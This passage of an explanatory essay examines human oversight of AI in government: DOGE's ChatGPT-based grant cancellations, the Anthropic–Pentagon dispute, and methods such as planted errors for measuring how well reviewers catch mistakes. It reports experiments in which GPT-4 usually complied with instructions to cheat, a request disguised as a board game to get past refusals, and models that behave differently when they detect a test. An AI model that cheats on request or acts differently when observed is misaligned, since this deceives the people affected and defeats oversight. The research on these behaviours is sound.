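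DOGE might well have cancelled most of the grants without ChatGPT. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". McMahon counted 1,057 grants that officials cancelled solely because they had labelled them as DEI. Officials cancelled the remaining 400 or so at least partly for other reasons.

Nearly everyone involved could say that someone or something else was responsible. In court, government lawyers blamed ChatGPT for the classifications and maintained that McDonald had made the final decision. McDonald had told Fox by e-mail that the decision was DOGE's, though he later testified that he "was the final decider". The agency's chief information officer told one recipient that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening", although he had helped compile the spreadsheet that DOGE started from. Most of these statements came after the fact, so they are better evidence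 of how people avoid blame than of what they felt when they acted. But McDonald sent his e-mail before most of the cancellation letters went out, so he already regarded the decision as DOGE's while he was objecting to it, and McMahon found that it was.

### Cheating through a machine

Experiments give more direct evidence that people behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 of them. In one, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to do it.

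| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to use the machine. People apparently find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the cheating. An official who tells a system to "maximise savings" can avoid thinking about which families will lose money.

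The figure for the dial probably overstates the dishonesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time, which is about what Köbis and colleagues found. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a third to a half of those who cheated chose the maximum-profit setting, whereas random choice would have put only a sixth of them there. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

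In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine, and asked for about as much cheating from each. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time, even though the humans earned a bonus for following instructions. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the corresponding compliance rates were 26 and 61 percent.

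Of the 390 people, 55 asked the machine to cheat fully. At the compliance rates in the die game, GPT-4 would carry out about 51 of those requests and human agents would carry out about 23.

Köbis and colleagues then tested warnings. Three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. An institution would therefore have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and forbid it specifically, which is hard if its own leaders want it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also small, since nobody could earn more than 60 cents from ten rolls.

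Delegating to a machine can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they acted through software agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The temptation to do wrong through someone else is also not new, as the paper describes an older experiment without machines in which people who could pick someone to share out money for them tended to choose whoever gave the least away.

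### Would people have refused?

Large wrongs have usually needed the cooperation of many people, such as clerks to draw up lists and officers to carry out orders. Some of those people refuse, but software that replaces them might not. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening.

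Suppose each person asked to do something wrong has a 42 percent chance of agreeing, as in the die game. If a plan needs five people, there is only about a 1 percent chance that all five will agree. If it needs one person and the boss can ask five in turn, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one will agree, the same as when asking GPT-4. Refusal therefore protects the public mainly when a plan needs many people at once, and AI weakens that protection by reducing the number of people needed.

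This calculation assumes that people decide independently. In a real office they watch one another and fear the same boss, so they often comply together, as local officials did during China's famine. The human safeguard that AI might remove was therefore often weak already. At the NEH, staff drew up the first list of grants, and McDonald objected but let DOGE use his name. The agency's people slowed the work by roughly two or three weeks, judging by Cavanaugh's complaint that it had dragged on that long.

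Models can refuse too, and a model's refusal could matter more than a clerk's because every copy of the model will tend to refuse the same request. But the model has to recognise what it is helping with. ChatGPT received one grant description at a time and a harmless-looking question, with no indication in it that a yes could end the grant. A clerk who had answered that question a thousand times would probably have worked out why it was being asked. Users can also disguise a request, as Touchent did by presenting a nuclear strike as a move in a board game.

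Machines may make up for some of this by leaving more evidence, as Köbis and colleagues point out. An official who cancels a grant out of dislike can keep the reason to himself, but in the grants case there was a written record of Fox's method. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to produce more, it handed over about 3,700, and the lawyers obtained the question, the answers and a column headed "DEI Rationale".

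Those records helped only because the recipients knew they had lost their money and could sue. Even then, the judgment came 13 months after the cancellations. Someone whose messages a government reads in secret may never know they have grounds to sue.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells a model can also try to limit what a government does with it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for all lawful purposes.

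NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude in either of those ways, and that President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions on national security grounds. There is a good democratic argument for that position, since voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic. Commanders also have reason to worry about relying on software whose maker might object to an operation.

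Anthropic held that the two uses should stay off-limits. It also argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing, which could threaten every contractor whose views the government dislikes. The grants case suggests that "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit, because the government also called those cancellations lawful, and recipients waited more than a year for a final ruling. The law may also have left some kinds of surveillance unregulated because no agency had enough staff to attempt them.

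On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

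On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further challenge.

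The courts were deciding whether the government could exclude a supplier, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise. A government can get around one company's limits in the same way as one official's refusal, because if it can choose among five suppliers, it needs only one to agree. Anthropic's limits were also narrow. They would not have stopped the strike on the school in Minab, whether or not it was lawful, because no fully autonomous weapon chose the target. The Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic has also given Anthropic's competitors a commercial reason not to ask for limits of their own.

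## Which checks reduce errors, and how well do they work?

Officials or suppliers can stop a deliberately wrong decision by refusing to cooperate. Institutions rely on routine checks to catch honest mistakes, but they seldom publish how many errors those checks catch, even though this is not difficult to measure.

### Planting errors

An office can measure its catch rate, the share of errors its reviewers stop, by planting errors. Suppose it takes 950 genuine recommendations, adds 50 that it knows are wrong, and sends all 1,000 to its reviewers without revealing which are which. If they stop 20 of the 50, the catch rate is 40 percent. With so few planted errors, the true rate could be from about 27 to 54 percent, so a small change from one test to the next could easily be chance.

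The test also gives an estimate of the number of unplanted errors. If reviewers catch 40 percent of errors and stopped 12 genuine recommendations that turned out to be wrong, there were probably about 30 such errors, of which about 18 got through. Airports run a similar test with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones, because obvious errors, such as a claimant's birth year given as 1826, are too easy to catch. Past mistakes by the same system are a better source, although they leave out the kinds of mistake that nobody ever found. The office should also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

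Even a careful test with planted errors will probably make reviewers look slightly better at catching errors than they normally are, because people watch an unreliable system more closely. If the system is normally wrong 2 percent of the time, adding 50 cases with planted errors to 1,000 real ones raises the error rate to about 7 percent. The added cases also increase the reviewing work by about 5 percent.

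The office can test for errors of omission by hiding known frauds among the claims that the model scored as safe. If nobody opens those claims, the catch rate will be zero.

### Override rates and time per case

Most offices' computer logs already record how long reviewers spend on each case. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, a reviewer can read at most 80 in an eight-hour day, so someone who approves 300 in a day must have approved at least 220 without reading them properly. Long times are weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

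The other measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that European and British data protection guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a low override rate can mean different things. In each of these three invented offices, reviewers override 20 of every 1,000 recommendations.

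| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Poor system, reviewers who stop only obvious errors | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Good system, reviewers who override at random | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |

To look independent, an office could raise its override rate to 10 percent by rejecting more recommendations at random, but nearly all of the extra overrides would be mistakes.

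An office can learn more from a complete absence of overrides if it knows the system's error rate. If a system is wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves 500 of its recommendations in a row has probably let about ten errors through.

### Deciding first

People can't simply copy the machine's answer if they have to record their own before seeing it. Green cites two studies in which making a preliminary decision like this improved how people used an algorithm. Deciding first may also partly explain why people followed bad advice less often in the aircraft experiments than in the chatbot puzzles.

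Asking staff for an unaided decision in every case uses up most of the time the AI was meant to save. If an unaided decision takes 20 minutes and checking the AI's recommendation takes five, 1,000 cases take 333 hours instead of 83. An office could ask for an unaided decision in a random tenth of cases, which would bring the total to about 108 hours. The office would also learn how often its staff and the AI disagree and, once it knew the right answers, which of them was more accurate. The other nine-tenths of cases would get no direct protection.

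People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may also keep their own answer when the AI's is better. Deciding first is therefore most useful where staff are good at the task.

### Training

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports on the experiment in which cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, and West Point had made people and machines a special academic focus in 2024-25. But nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive training or not, so the headline overstates the evidence. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious, telling Defense One that the study "suggests" training could work and that cadets' training probably isn't typical of the military.

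Green cites older research in which training reduced some forms of automation bias but did not eliminate it. Professional expertise doesn't eliminate it either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. (That is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show that the AI made them worse overall.)

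Training costs less than most other checks, but an institution loses the benefit when trained people leave or are busy elsewhere, as in HMRC's rollout.

### Second sources and second models

The remedy for bad data is a second, independent source, such as payroll records alongside airline records, because training won't help a reviewer who is looking at a false record. In HMRC's pilot, the payroll check removed 12 percent of matches. As a rough estimate, removing the same share of the 23,700 or so cases in the rollout would have spared about 2,800 claimants an enquiry. That is only a fifth of the 14,400 whom HMRC wrongly suspected, perhaps because many eligible claimants had no recent wages on the payroll system.

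The check was still worth having, but it needed experienced staff, and every extra database an office searches reduces somebody's privacy. A second source can also be wrong, so when two records disagree, it is usually sensible to look further rather than assume that the newer or more convenient one is right.

Asking two different models the same question can catch mistakes that only one of them makes. This works less well than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and an office has a person examine every case where they disagree and otherwise acts on the first model's answer.

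| | Errors unrelated | 60 errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the models disagree | 180 | 80 |
| First model's errors among them | 90 | 40 |
| First model's errors that nobody examines | 10 | 60 |

Even with 60 shared errors, the first model is wrong in half of the 80 cases that a person examines, compared with one in ten cases picked at random, so the review is a good use of that person's time. The 60 remaining errors are dangerous because an official may trust those answers more after two models have agreed. A person who decides separately is likely to give a better second opinion than a second model, since people and AI tend to make different mistakes.

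### Delays for acts that nobody can undo

A delay allows time for evidence to emerge before a mistake does harm, though it doesn't correct anything by itself. Delaying makes most sense when waiting has few downsides and the act is hard to reverse.

HMRC now gives claimants a month to prove their eligibility before stopping their payments, and waiting like this can cost little. At £27.05 a week, an extra month of Child Benefit for each of the 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1.1 million if they had one child each. That is about 2 percent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it protected, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of the extra payments. Eligible families who replied in time would have kept their payments.

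In war, how much a delay matters depends on the target. A missile launcher on a truck may be gone in an hour, but a building will still be there tomorrow. A commander could require a fresh check of every fixed site and still allow quick strikes on vehicles. But this rule would not have required a fresh check before the Kabul strike, because the target was a moving car that officers believed was about to be used to kill people.

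### Small trials

A trial can expose faults in a system's design before they affect everyone. Green proposes testing first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use the system. Under this proposal, an agency would adopt the system only if people made better decisions with it than without it, and would keep monitoring afterwards. Monitoring matters because people can drift back to their old habits, as Kentucky's judges did after risk scores were introduced.

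Small trials can miss rare errors. If 300 cases produce no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 in a million decisions. A trial also can't find a fault that doesn't affect the cases it tests. A trial held only in London would not have revealed the problem with Northern Ireland's land border.

Language models are also harder to test because they now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to an international AI safety review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), produced with help from more than 100 experts. An office can partly get around this by running the model on live cases while staff continue to make the decisions, which keeps the test as close as possible to ordinary work. This takes time, and for some months the office pays for both the model and the staff. The results also don't help if managers ignore them, as HMRC did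 with its own pilot.

### Appeals that stop a programme

An ordinary appeal corrects one decision but doesn't fix a fault that affects many others, as with Australia's tribunal rulings during Robodebt. Appeals could do more if a set number of successful ones on the same ground automatically paused the whole programme.

Suppose a sound programme loses 10 percent of its appeals, and the rule is to pause a programme if it loses 20 or more in any fixed batch of 100. Chance alone would trigger a pause of the sound programme in about one batch in 500. A programme that should lose 30 percent of its appeals would be paused 99 percent of the time. A false alarm would delay everyone whose case was right.

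Such a rule depends on people appealing, and many don't know how or don't find out in time. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city judge welfare claims. They asked eight people from the city, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map how the software and its oversight fitted together. The maps showed possible hazards missing from the city's public register of algorithms, including people being unable to contest wrong decisions. The study was too small to show how often this happens, but it took few resources and found a weakness in an official safeguard. An office could rely less on appeals by also re-examining a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

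### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, migration, employment and access to essential services. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that the article requires only that a person be able to override the output, not that a person be present.

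Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the maker must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation to carry out, but the Act does not oblige the organisation to do so. For example, a vendor could recommend two reviewers per case and an agency could assign only one.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the clause on automation bias into questions for an auditor, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the system offers alternatives instead of a single answer. The questions are sensible, but an agency could answer yes to all of them without knowing what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch.

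None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum. The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in developing that knowledge. The Act does not cover military uses.

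The US government's main AI rule for its civilian agencies is the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025). For high-impact AI, it requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, suitable human oversight and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, and it cannot exempt a system by adding a human approver.

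The memo lets an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". It also exempts limited pilots from the minimum practices, although agencies must still apply those practices where practicable. It sets no standard for how many errors overseers must catch, and it excludes national security systems. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance, but Brookings found that required risk information was missing for most high-impact uses already in operation.

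For weapons, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would specify more of what it requires. Operators would need a way to intervene, systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting.

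Those logs could supply some of the missing figures on how often military systems go wrong. But the draft assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In the same week, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

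### Green's objection

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such rules can do harm. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

He first objects that people can't do the job of catching an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because they expect it to judge better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the decision themselves. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants and jailed them instead. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make oversight worse by persuading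 people to trust a wrong answer.

Green also thinks promising oversight leads people to accept bad systems and shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, officers who threw out nine in ten false matches would still be left with more than two false matches for every true one.

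Green's other example is a Wisconsin case in which the state's highest court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be good enough to justify those changes.

He proposes that agencies prove in public, before they adopt a system, that it suits the decision and that people can really oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject it.

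*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies that oversight can work if overseers have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the case, control over their own behaviour, and the right intentions. A tired analyst with a quota fails at least one of these conditions, and an official who wants the answer to be yes fails another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and spreading it across several people and organisations. Both papers concede much of Green's case by accepting that putting a person in the process does not guarantee effective oversight.

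Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees with Green about the false sense of security but worries that human control can add errors. American F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during aircraft carrier launches because the computer handles them better. Kahn wants militaries to rely more on testing, training and clear procedures. The F/A-18 example is persuasive for a task that a computer has performed many times with an immediate, visible result, but much less so for choosing targets, where a mistake may stay hidden for years.

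Green's claim that people can't supervise algorithms is too sweeping. He notes an exception himself, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and in the pooled experiments, people with AI usually did better than people alone. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that oversight is unreliable unless someone has tested it. His point about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. When reporters questioned the tools used on Veterans Affairs contracts and on targets in Gaza, the tools' defenders pointed to human review, but none published the share of errors that reviewers caught.

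His remedy has drawbacks too. Public approval takes time, during which the old human errors continue, and armed forces can't hold public hearings on secret systems. The public can also approve an unjust system. But the demand for evidence before adoption doesn't depend on public approval, and a military could meet it in private.

Oversight is even harder when software acts by itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to what an AI agent has done may not be effective enough to satisfy Article 14, so people would also have to anticipate problems and design for them. The 45-minute trading software failure at Knight Capital is a good argument for doing so.

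### AI as the checker

When there is too much for people to read, software might check some of it. Caputo proposes that courts, Congress and the public use AI to examine the assumptions behind agencies' decisions. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions, and a large enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies. Judges would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their AI properly. One audit could cover many thousands of decisions, which would take much less work than reviewing each one. No court has adopted this design, and its value would depend on how good the audits were.

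80,000 Hours wants people to speed up the arrival of AI fact-checkers, forecasting systems and tools for verifying agreements. Useful technology often arrives late. The technology behind the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines existed by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines came only in late 2020. Companies will build some decision tools anyway, so 80,000 Hours recommends working on those the market neglects. It acknowledges that this work could also speed up dangerous AI or help people with bad aims, and suggests a few hundred people should try it before many more join.

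An AI checker needs to make different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose one model drafts 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a second model catches 90 percent of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, ten errors remain. If it shares the fault that caused half of the errors and misses all 50 of those, but still catches 90 percent of the rest, 55 remain. An official who had seen only the 90 percent figure would expect ten.

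Buying the checker from another company is therefore not enough. It helps more to give it different evidence, such as a library catalogue for checking references or a recent photograph for checking a target file. Maven can now re-examine intelligence, but it can't find a contradicting note in a system it can't search.

An office can test a software checker, like a human reviewer, by planting errors for it to find. The most useful are mistakes the first model has actually made, because they show whether the checker has the same weaknesses. The office should plant them among live cases, in case the checker behaves differently when it detects a test. It should also retest its human reviewers after introducing the checker, since people may stop looking for errors if they believe software has already found them.
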